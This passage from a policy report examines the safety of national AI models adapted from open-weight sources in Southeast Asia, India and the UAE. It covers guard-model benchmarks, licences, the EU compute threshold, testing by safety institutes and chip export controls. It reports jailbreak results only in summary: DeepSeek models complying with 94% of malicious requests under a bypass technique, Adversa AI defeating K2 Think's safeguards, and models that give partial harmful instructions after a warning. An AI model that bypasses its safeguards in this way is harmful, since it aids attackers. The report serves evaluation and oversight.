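A developer can add a guard model without changing the main model's weights, and the guard keeps working even if the main model's refusals have weakened. The developer can also keep the guard when it changes the source model, which is useful for a builder like AI Singapore that switches between suppliers.

Most guards work best in English. Tasawong and colleagues compared 11 guard models, four commercial moderation services and nine chat models prompted to act as guards. In the scores below, 100 would mean a guard ranked every harmful request above every harmless one. The general requests are translations of standard safety tests. The cultural requests ask for content about things people in a particular country should not do.

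| Guard | General requests, English | General, regional languages | Cultural, English | Cultural, regional languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters (Meta) | 93.9 | 90.4 | 56.7 | 47.4 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion (Meta) | 92.6 | 84.6 | 46.0 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion (Alibaba) | 94.1 | 90.6 | 55.0 | 45.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 78.3 | 45.5 | 40.3 |
| LionGuard 2 (Singapore) | 85.6 | 72.7 | 46.7 | 41.9 |
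| SEA-LION v4, Gemma version, acting as a guard | 90.9 | 88.5 | 65.4 | 64.7 |

Across all the models, scores were 5 to 6 points lower on average in regional languages than in English, and lowest in Tamil and Burmese. The drop from general to cultural requests was much larger, about 36 points, but some of that drop comes from how the researchers scored the test. Annotators called many of the cultural requests "sensitive" or could not agree on them, and the researchers counted those as safe. That left fewer harmful requests to find, which lowers this kind of score even for an equally good guard. When the researchers scored replies instead of requests, they counted the sensitive ones as harmful, and the drop was only 21 points. The guards are weak on local taboos, but the 36-point drop probably overstates how weak.

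Even a better guard can't settle every question, because people in the same country can disagree about what is safe. Annotators in Thailand disagreed about whether criticism of the royal family was safe, and Malaysians would probably disagree about Bumiputera privileges. The guards that Tasawong and colleagues examined most closely gave confident verdicts on such requests instead of intermediate scores, so an operator could not easily pick out the doubtful ones for human review.

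Guards trained on local data do better in some tests. Lemofouet and colleagues report that SEALGuard, trained on about 266,000 prompts and covering Southeast Asian languages, improved on Llama Guard by 48% in blocking harmful prompts. CultureGuard, trained on 386,000 examples in nine languages, including Hindi and Thai, beat guards trained on translated English data in non-English tests. LionGuard 2 outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks. Its results in the table may be weak partly because its developers built it for Singapore's mix of languages, while the regional average includes Thai, Burmese and Vietnamese.

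SEA-LION did better on the cultural requests than any of the dedicated guards in the table. When Tasawong and colleagues added an instruction to consider the country's norms, SEA-LION's score on cultural requests in regional languages rose by another 7.3 points, while GPT-4o and a large Llama model got slightly worse. The instruction seems to help only a model that has already learned the norms, and SEA-LION had learned them from regional text without any training as a guard. These results may be the best safety argument for a national model so far. However, running a second model with 27 billion parameters on every request can double an operator's computing bill.

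Guards can miss harmful content or flag harmless content, and an operator can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Llama Guard 3 tended to miss harmful content. It classified both the request and the reply as safe in a quarter of the cases where both were harmful, and it missed almost every harmful reply to an innocent-looking request. Gemma 3 27B flagged too much harmless content. Many operators block content when the guard's estimated probability of harm is above 0.5, but for two of the guards, including Llama Guard 3, a threshold of about 0.1 best balanced the two errors. Lowering the threshold requires no extra computation, but it blocks more legitimate requests, and an operator would have to find the right setting separately for Malay, Tamil and Hindi.

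A country that wants to avoid depending on one supplier faces the same choice with guard models as with source models. Among the dedicated guards compared, Alibaba's was best at screening replies and Meta's was best at screening requests. Before using Alibaba's guard, an adapter should check whether it also treats questions about Taiwan or Xinjiang as unsafe.

Once the weights are public, a guard protects only the services whose operators use it. Someone who wants help with an attack can run SEA-LION or K2 Think on a private machine without a guard. But that person could also download Qwen or Llama and remove its refusals, so a national model adds to the danger mainly where it is more capable than the model it was built on, for instance at explaining something dangerous in fluent Burmese. Most people will use an adapted model through an app or a government website, whose operator can keep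 a guard running. AI Singapore leaves that work to the companies that build on its models. GoTo, which adapted SEA-LION for its Gojek app in Indonesia, has to protect its customers from the effects of two or more rounds of training, though it controlled only the last.

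## Who tests and certifies the adapted models

If GoTo's assistant gives an Indonesian customer dangerous advice, the cause could be Meta's original training, AI Singapore's regional text or GoTo's own examples, and each organization can blame the other two. Testing rules could settle who should have caught the problem, but most are voluntary or still in draft, and the main binding one, in the European Union, excludes nearly everyone who adapts a model.

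### Where each duty ends

The source developer alone decides whether to publish a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer may release an advanced model's weights. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by the same three researchers, describes how differently companies handled the decision in 2025. OpenAI delayed its GPT-OSS models and trained them to carry out malicious tasks to see how dangerous they could become. It released the models after concluding that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI tested for deliberate misuse, but to help adapters, a developer would also have to measure how training a model on harmless Malay or Hindi text affects its refusals.

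After publication, the licence sets out what the adapter owes the source developer, which is mostly a matter of names and notices.

| Licence | Source models | Main duties for a modified version |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1 | Keep the copyright notice and licence text |
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3, Mistral Small 3 | Keep notices and licence text, mark changed files |
| Llama 3.1 Community License | Llama 3.1 | Display "Built with Llama", begin the new model's name with "Llama", follow Meta's acceptable use policy |
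| Gemma Terms of Use | Gemma 3 | Mark changed files, bind later users to Google's list of prohibited uses |

None of these licences requires an adapter to test whether the model still refuses harmful requests, and under all four the source model comes "as is", without a warranty. As Meta's licence requires, AI Singapore includes "Llama" in the name of its third-generation Llama version, Llama-SEA-LION. A buyer can learn from the name where the model came from, but not how it behaves. Meta and Google forbid harmful uses, but they can do little to enforce the ban because anyone can copy the weights. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Llama although its licence prohibits military use.

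The organization that adapts a model can also pass responsibility for safety on to others, as AI Singapore did when it left safety training for SEA-LION 4.5 to developers and users. The responsibility then falls to the ministry or company that runs the model, which can filter answers and watch for complaints but usually knows the least about how the model was made. A regulator typically gets involved only after something has gone wrong, unless a law gives it an earlier role.

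Malaysia's government proposes to divide responsibility more clearly. On 10 July 2026 it published a consultation paper on an AI bill, which Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) summarises. A "developer" would be anyone who materially shapes what a system can do or what risks it creates, including anyone who trains a model, adapts it for a specific use, builds it into a larger system or modifies it later. A "deployer" would be anyone who decides whether, where and how people use the system. One organisation could be both, and its accountability would depend on how much control it has at each stage.

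Under this definition, Zetrix would be a developer of NurAI no matter how much of the model came from DeepSeek. The bill would also cover systems that run abroad if Malaysians use them, so in principle it could reach AI Singapore or Alibaba. But a regulator in Kuala Lumpur would struggle to make Alibaba explain its training data, and most of the work would probably fall to the Malaysian adapter. The paper exempts personal use and systems used solely for national defence or security.

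### The European threshold

The European Union draws the line by the amount of computing. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 on the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a model provider's duties only if

C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. AI Singapore's continued pretraining of Qwen3-32B came to about 0.28% of Alibaba's pretraining, or roughly one part in 120 of what the threshold requires. To cross it, AI Singapore would have had to train on about 12 trillion tokens instead of 100 billion. The Act applies only to models on the European market, so this is an illustration and not a judgement on AI Singapore's legal position. But few adapters anywhere do that much training. Even the trillion Arabic tokens that the Saudi company Humain reports would reach a third only if its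 source model had learned from about three trillion or fewer.

The guidelines set a fallback threshold for modifiers who cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took. If the original is below the Act's "systemic risk" level, which the law presumes a model reaches at 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². AI Singapore's 1.9 × 10²² operations would be 58% of that. So the same adaptation is far below the threshold if the source developer publishes its token count, as Alibaba did, but fairly close to it if the developer keeps the count secret.

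A computing threshold is practical because adapters can estimate their computing use before training starts, and without some cut-off thousands of small firms and hobbyists would face paperwork designed for companies like Google. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to the effect on safeguards. Hawkins and colleagues more than tripled a small model's compliance in Portuguese by training it on 1,000 harmless examples, which amounted to less than a millionth of its original training. Crossing the threshold would not necessarily help either, because for most models the modifier only has to document the changes and the data behind them. The Act requires adversarial testing only for models with systemic risk. Malaysia's proposed definition fits adapted models better because it is based on what the adapter shaped rather than how much computing was used.

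### Singapore's voluntary tests

Singapore has done more testing than the other three countries, all of it voluntary. In 2022, IMDA launched AI Verify, a testing framework and set of software tools that companies use to check their own systems. The AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary, also runs a "sandbox" for testing finished products, which covered 30 applications from 14 sectors between February 2025 and May 2026. The foundation planned to start accrediting private testing firms in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026). Testing the finished application makes sense because it includes the operator's filters and approved documents. But accredited firms will be testing their own customers' products, a conflict of interest that also exists in financial auditing.

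The Singapore AI Safety Institute tests the models themselves. In early 2025 it led a test of safeguards in ten languages with institutes from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes about 700 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to bypass a model's instructions. The institutes translated the prompts into nine languages, including Malay and Telugu. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on its own testing platform. A third model judged the answers, and native speakers checked its judgments.

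One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. In Malay, Telugu and several other languages, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. The judging model often accepted these answers because of the warning. It disagreed with the human annotators on 15% of Telugu answers and 18.9% of Japanese ones, both more than the 11.4-point gap between the two tested models.

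A team choosing a source model would want to know which of the two scored 85%, but the institutes anonymised the results. They also ran the tests only once and included no national model. A smaller version of Gemma 2 was the source for one of the third-generation SEA-LION models. If Singapore's institute had tested that SEA-LION model too, it could have measured how AI Singapore's training affected refusals in Malay.

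A later exercise tested models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). The institutes presented both exercises mainly as a way to improve testing methods, so it would be unfair to criticise them for not certifying models, but the gap in certification remains.

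IMDA did include a national model in an earlier test of cultural bias. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 specialists in language, society and culture from nine countries tested four models in November 2024. The national model was a version of SEA-LION built on Gemma 2, and the others came from Anthropic, Meta and the Canadian company Cohere. The participants had to write as ordinary users would, without trying to trick the models, and flag biased answers. Annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 flags, and in 86% of the accepted cases one prompt had been enough to produce the biased answer.

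Annotators upheld 67% of the flags in regional languages and 49% of those in English. These percentages cover only answers already flagged as biased, so they do not measure how often the models are biased in normal use. The main totals also combine all four models, so they cannot be used to compare SEA-LION with Llama. AI Singapore developed SEA-LION and was also Singapore's partner institute for the exercise. IMDA reduced the risk of favouritism by hiding the models' names from participants.

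### India and the UAE

India's government announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025, organised as a network of universities and research bodies. The national AI governance guidelines of November 2025 assign it technical work such as research, testing methods and draft standards, while a governance group coordinates policy between ministries. The guidelines recommend relying on existing laws and voluntary commitments for now, so the institute can advise but cannot block a release. In March 2024 the IT ministry had taken a stricter approach, telling platforms to get the government's permission before offering insufficiently tested models to the public, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later after start-ups protested.

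*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent exercise covered Hindi and Telugu although no Indian institute belonged to the network, and that automated judging was least reliable in those two languages and Kiswahili. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras represented India in IMDA's challenge. Its experts asked to test for caste bias, which the American benchmark IMDA started from does not cover. IMDA reported that India's national AI programme was considering a similar exercise in languages beyond Hindi.

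In the UAE, the safety scores for both versions of K2 Think come from its developers, and it is unclear whether any Emirati body independently tests state-backed models before release. Foreign companies have done some of the outside testing. Adversa AI, for example, got past the first version's safeguards. Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which sets the emirate's AI policy, would be an obvious body to order such tests, but Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who became its chairman when Abu Dhabi created it in January 2024, also chairs G42, one of the two organisations behind K2 Think.

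### Malaysia's safety institute and the Shariah certificate

Malaysia's arrangements are newer. The government set up a National AI Office in December 2024 and made it a permanent agency, AI Malaysia Berhad, in July 2026. GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute to steer national AI* reports that the launch also introduced a Malaysia AI Safety Institute, which is to give regulators and organisations technical help assessing risks. Four months later, the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament that the government was still developing the institute, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026).

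The bill that would give such tests legal force is also unfinished. The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reports that the minister expected to present it early in 2027 and that it would include testing and human oversight for high-risk systems. Developers and deployers would have to report incidents, including near misses, to a central AI authority that could investigate them. The bill would ban only systems developed or deployed with intent to cause harm. Companies would themselves carry out the duties that Baker McKenzie lists for high-risk systems, such as risk assessment and documentation.

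The proposal defines harm as death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of liberty or "contravention of any written law". The last category could bring the state's values into safety testing. If a Malaysian assistant helped a user write a speech against Bumiputera privileges, the Sedition Act might make that answer a reportable harm, alongside injuries. Refusing more political questions could then improve a model's safety record. Testers could guard against this by reporting dangerous answers separately from politically forbidden ones.

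Religious certification is at an even earlier stage. On 13 September 2025, the religious affairs branch of the Prime Minister's Department signed a letter of intent with Zetrix, but the letter did not certify anything. Zetrix AI (2025) said in a press release that the two sides "propose to collaborate" on certification standards for AI based on Islamic principles. JAKIM would play a central role in guiding NurAI's certification and would run an official channel on NurAI for religious rulings and halal information.

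JAKIM is a plausible certifier because it already accredits halal certification bodies in nearly 50 countries. But a language model is harder to certify than food. An inspector who checks a factory's ingredients and methods can expect the next batch to be much the same, whereas a model can answer the same question differently depending on its wording or language, and an update can change thousands of answers at once. JAKIM could more realistically certify a process, including who sits on the board of scholars, which texts the model searches and when it refers users to a qualified person. It would also have to decide which rulings count, since Malaysia's states each have their own Islamic authorities and a fatwa has legal force only in a state that has formally adopted it.

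A Shariah audit might miss the most serious fault that Colville and colleagues found in NurAI, that it gave religious reasons for Beijing's positions, because an examiner might ask only about prayer, inheritance and finance. JAKIM also has reasons not to examine NurAI too closely, since it would be running a service on the product it was helping to certify, and both sides committed in the letter to promoting Malaysia as a global centre for Islamic AI. Zetrix, formerly MY E.G. Services, has supplied electronic government services since 2000. The Sun Malaysia reported Chan Tzu Kit's proposal for annual independent audits, which would suit NurAI better if the auditor were neither the company nor JAKIM.

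### Outside auditors and their interests

Foreign auditors have no stake in whether a Malaysian or Emirati model succeeds, but they often stand to gain if the model it was built on fails. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common technique for bypassing refusals, the most resistant of the three complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", an argument that in Malaysia would apply to American models too. CAISI has since evaluated later Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

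Lutnick's motive does not make the measurements wrong. A gap of 86 percentage points is too large to explain by the choice of questions alone, and other laboratories can repeat the test because the weights are public. The gap is a good reason to run the same requests on NurAI, but NurAI's result cannot be predicted from it because adaptation can increase or decrease refusals.

European researchers tend to look for Chinese influence. The China Media Project's study, funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, and CEIAS's study both concentrated on Beijing's positions. Both found problems, but a government that relied on them alone would learn little about what its own model inherits from Llama or Mistral. Security companies such as Adversa AI have a commercial reason to find and publicise weaknesses. University researchers have fewer commercial interests but rarely return to test the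 next version.

None of the auditors in this table could have stopped a release, and most of their results are of limited use to someone choosing an adapted model.

| Test | Adapted models included | Access | Results for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint multilingual exercise, 2025 | None | Singapore's institute ran the open weights | Anonymised |
| IMDA's bias challenge, 2024 | A third-generation SEA-LION | Chat window with hidden names | Main totals combine the models |
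| CAISI on DeepSeek, 2025 | None | Downloaded weights | Published |
| China Media Project, 2026 | NurAI, SEA-LION, K2 Think and others | Chat services and downloaded copies | Examples, with few rates |
| Ito and Takaguchi, 2025 | Four Japanese derivatives of Qwen | Open weights | Scores published, names withheld |

### Builder, customer and examiner

In Singapore, the same public bodies pay for the national models and for much of the testing. The National Research Foundation funds the programme behind SEA-LION, which IMDA launched with AI Singapore and another research agency. The foundation and IMDA also gave S$50 million to the Digital Trust Centre, the university centre that houses Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to the centre's *About Us*. IMDA, the institute's official partner, describes itself as wearing "three concurrent hats", as economic developer, regulator and promoter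 of digital inclusion, and presents the combination as an advantage. AI Malaysia's *FAQ* similarly lists both the national drive to adopt AI and the safety institute among the agency's functions. In India, the IndiaAI Mission pays for Sarvam's access to chips and set up the country's safety institute.

There is no evidence that any of these bodies has softened a result, and IMDA's report on bias includes many embarrassing answers. A conflict of interest is more likely to affect what they test. An agency that helped pay for a model has little reason to commission a comparison that might show the model is less safe than the free open-weight model it was adapted from.

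Governments can reply that outsiders would not recognise the harm. In IMDA's challenge, a participant asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and told the model to choose suitable names. It gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. A Singaporean immediately recognises three ethnic stereotypes that an auditor in Washington or Stockholm might miss. The law also varies by country. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese in the joint multilingual exercise, found that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada.

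The reply is right about who should write the questions and judge the answers, but that doesn't mean the government should decide what to publish. Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent if the evaluators use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. They add that evaluators must be able to run the tests and keep repeating them over time. The institutes that led the joint exercises also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent test, but the records don't show it running any model. Canada was in much the same position, so poverty alone doesn't explain Kenya's role.

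Adan and colleagues also examined 12 African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing were at most partly independent. The two teams that controlled both were highly independent, although the researchers acknowledge that their definitions partly create this link. One of the two, a South African sentiment analysis project, used a university's own hardware and some rented cloud computing, and had no outside funding.

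Open weights make this kind of independence easier. Universiti Sains Malaysia, which took part in IMDA's challenge, could download SEA-LION and its source model and test both without asking permission. It could not do this with ILMU, whose weights are closed. Neighbouring countries could also test each other's models. ASEAN's leaders agreed in October 2025 to establish a regional AI safety network, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). An Indonesian institute would know many of the relevant taboos, could judge Malay answers with some help, and has no financial stake in SEA-LION or NurAI.

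### What a sufficient audit would contain

Auditors should ask the source model and the adapted model the same questions in English and every language the product supports, and if the source model is Chinese, in Chinese too. They should give separate scores for dangerous requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and political and cultural subjects. They should test the weights alone and then the finished service with its filters, using the same compressed copy the operator runs.

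Testing the models would take little computing power. If an auditor put 700 questions, about as many as in the joint exercise, to two 32-billion-parameter models in seven languages, five times each, the models would produce 49,000 answers. At 500 tokens per answer and about two operations per parameter per token, that would take roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 0.01% of what AI Singapore used to adapt Qwen.

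People's time would cost far more. At two minutes per answer, reading all 49,000 would take over 1,600 hours. Another model could do most of the scoring, and native speakers could check one answer in ten in about 160 hours. The judging model and human annotators often disagreed in Telugu and Japanese, so the auditor would need to report the error rate in each language and check more answers where it was high.

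The auditor should name the exact version tested and agree with the developer, before seeing any results, that it will publish them. A certificate should lapse when the weights change. If the developer switches to a new source model, both that model and its derivative need a new audit.

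## What the United States and China can withhold

Adapters do not always choose when to change source models, because a developer may stop publishing weights or a government may stop it from doing so. But Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. If both superpowers stopped supplying AI tomorrow, the copies of SEA-LION and NurAI on local servers would still work the same next week.

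Engineers could also keep adapting them for some time. The largest continued pretraining run for the third-generation SEA-LION models took about 15,400 GPU-hours, so one server with eight comparable chips could repeat it in about 80 days. Pretraining a large model or serving millions of users takes far more hardware. A cut-off would therefore do little damage at first and more each year, as foreign models improved and local demand outgrew the chips already in the country.

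### Malaysia's Huawei announcement

Malaysia found out in May 2025 how little room it had to buy chips from China. On 19 May the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched what the state news agency, Bernama, described as the region's first sovereign AI system to cover everything from chips to applications. Bernama's *Malaysia Launches Region's First Sovereign Full-Stack AI Infrastructure* (2025) reports that a server with eight AI chips would run DeepSeek's open model inside Malaysia, and that the companies Skyvast and Leadyo planned to install 3,000 chips by 2026. The first users included the Prime Minister's Office. Teo stressed that Malaysians would manage the data and that it would stay in the country, but at the same event she watched the launch of a data corridor between Cyberjaya and a free-trade zone in Shanghai.

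Bernama's report did not mention Huawei, but according to the online magazine Domino Theory, Teo said that Malaysia would be the first country outside China to use servers with Huawei's Ascend chips on a national scale. She called the launch "a national declaration" and warned that Malaysians risked running their technology on "infrastructure governed by others, under laws written by others".

The plan had official backing for about a day. Kamil (2025) reports in *Full-Stack AI Infrastructure Not A Government Initiative, Says MITI* that on 20 May Teo's office told Bloomberg it was retracting her remarks about Huawei. The trade ministry then said that the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated the project, and that Malaysia would comply with all applicable export control laws. Huawei denied selling Ascend chips to the Malaysian government, but this did not rule out a sale to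 a private company such as Skyvast. Anwar Ibrahim, the prime minister, said Malaysia remained "fiercely independent".

The evidence that American pressure caused the retreat is circumstantial but fairly strong. The US Commerce Department had recently warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could violate American export controls, though it later softened the wording. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, posted after the launch that "the full Chinese stack is here". Malaysia had been negotiating with Washington over tariffs and chips since 6 May. It also had a lot to lose. Domino Theory lists plans by Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle that total about $21 billion. Oracle's project alone could hold up to 131,000 Nvidia chips, while Skyvast and Leadyo had planned for 3,000 chips.

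The trade ministry gave another explanation, that a project this important needed more legal and operational checks. That may also be true, but a deputy minister had launched the system and the Prime Minister's Office was using it, so the government had been closer to the project than the ministry implied.

Three months later, in August 2025, Malaysia's deputy prime minister officiated at the launch of NurAI, which reportedly also started from DeepSeek's weights, and the government did not disown it. This suggests that the chips had caused more trouble than the model, and that Malaysia could use a Chinese model in public as long as it did not make Chinese hardware a national programme.

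### Who needs a licence for American chips

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted 18 close allies and would have capped most other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore, India and the UAE, at about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips each through 2027. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it has since treated these four countries very differently from one another.

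The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the rule's two main controls.

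One applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule measures computing by total processing performance:

TPP = (trillions of operations per second) × (bits per operation)

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million for all the chips serving such customers, or about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. The control still applies after the chips are sold, so an operator that later switches to Chinese tenants may also need a licence. Data centres that already had such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

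Under the other control, advanced AI chips now need a licence to go to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). India and the UAE are not among the five. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licensing rules.

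Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if the seller files reports. Google can therefore bring new chips into its Malaysian data centre without a licence, while YTL, which makes ILMU and has been building computing infrastructure with Nvidia, needs permission for the same chips. The exemption makes it easier for Malaysia to rent computing power from an American company than to own it.

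Malaysia has mostly chosen to comply with the American chip rules. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centre operators should follow them, and that the government would inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements once they were clear, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He had seen no evidence that tenants in Malaysia were re-exporting chips. Malaysia was, however, investigating the local unit of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. American officials suspect Megaspeed of helping to evade the controls, which it denies. Two weeks later Johari asked Washington for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips because his officials lacked proper records, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

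*Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anwar told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by US companies go only to the United States. It would not accept any condition that kept Chinese or other companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. That is a hedge, but it concerns chips that leave Malaysia and does nothing to secure the ones it needs to import. Anwar said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry.

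### The UAE's better terms

The UAE gained licence-free access while Malaysia and Singapore were losing it. On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department let the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42 and its subsidiary Core42, import advanced AI chips without a licence, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). American companies operating in the UAE can do so too. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that the UAE became the first Arab country in A:5, the export category for trusted partners.

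The department's published reasons had little to do with AI. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's role in the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what Washington got in return for relaxing the controls. The rule also promised favourable review of chip applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the commerce secretary testify about the decision to issue the rule. Because the terms depend so much on one administration's friendships,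 the next administration could change them.

Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that G42 may buy the most advanced processors without limit, on the condition that it becomes an American company within nine months. If G42, which helped build K2 Think, moves its headquarters to the United States, American authorities could use the CLOUD Act to demand data it holds in Abu Dhabi. The UAE would then have a secure supply of chips but lose the legal independence that a sovereign system is supposed to provide.

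Mattone's other concern is that G42 might rent its computing power to Beijing. The November rule partly addresses this, because the worldwide limit on Chinese customers also covers data centres in the UAE.

### What the trade agreements promise

A trade agreement could protect a country from sudden changes of this kind, but the agreements with Malaysia, India and Singapore do not.

Anwar and Trump signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. It commits Malaysia to cooperate with American export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them, but it would take effect only after both governments completed their domestic procedures. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had pushed Malaysia to sign, which left the agreement's status in doubt. In December Anwar still described the chip conditions as a matter of negotiation.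 Whether the agreement is in force makes little difference for imported chips, because American export law also covers chips made abroad with American technology, and Nvidia will not sell to a Malaysian buyer that breaks it.

India and the United States set out a political framework in a joint statement of February 2026 on an interim trade deal. They said they would greatly increase trade in technology products, including the graphics processors used in data centres. The statement is good evidence that the United States wants to sell India chips, but it does not oblige the United States to keep selling them.

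Singapore has the firmest legal commitment, a free trade agreement with the United States in force since 2004. But such a treaty helps little. The agreement has an exception for essential security, and the United States put Singapore on the list of five countries despite the agreement.

The UAE's A:5 status comes from an American regulation, which the Commerce Department can amend without Emirati consent. So although the UAE has the best access, its legal claim to that access is no firmer than the other countries' claims to theirs.

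### Cloud services and foreign engineers

An adapter can rent chips instead of owning them, as AI Singapore did from Google. The November rule does not stop a Singaporean institution from renting American computing, because the worldwide limit applies to customers from China and the other listed countries. However, a cloud provider can end its service much faster than a chip supplier can cause a shortage. An adapter that keeps copies of the weights, the regional text and the training code elsewhere could resume work on another provider's machines, but without those copies it could lose everything.

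Technical help is harder to store, though local staff would keep what they had learned if Google and Alibaba stopped helping AI Singapore, or DeepSeek stopped helping Zetrix. Singapore is in a better position than its modest budget suggests because its team has repeated much of the same process with each new source model. Zetrix has published too little about its work with DeepSeek to show how much of it Malaysian engineers could do alone.

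### China's draft export controls

Until mid-2026, most worries about access concerned American technology, while Chinese developers seemed willing to release their weights freely. On 8 July Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to their most advanced models. According to CNAS (2026), the options went as far as barring public release.

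Nine days later Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must encourage open source. In the same speech he called for AI to stay secure and controllable, and Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese leaders have paired these two goals for years. Webster concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them, though some observers thought the speech had settled the matter.

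In draft rules of 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft distinguishes between kinds of access.

| What a foreign user wants | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights or methods already public through open-source releases or papers | Exempt |
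| A new open-source release of a listed technology | Licence, with a simplified procedure |
| A restricted model deployed on servers abroad | Covered by the controls |
| Access through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |

The exemption protects the Qwen models that AI Singapore has already adapted, because they are public. The next Qwen model is not, and officials could delay or refuse its release if it contained a listed technology. A simplified licence may be a formality, but Alibaba would no longer decide by itself whether to publish.

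The last two rows are a problem for anyone who wants sovereign AI. A Malaysian company could keep sending its customers' questions to a model in China, but might be unable to run the same model in Kuala Lumpur. Many governments turned to open weights to avoid relying on models hosted abroad. The November rule on American chips has a similar effect, since it favours American data centres over Malaysian ones. Both superpowers have made their technology easier to rent than to own, probably because a supplier can stop a rented service.

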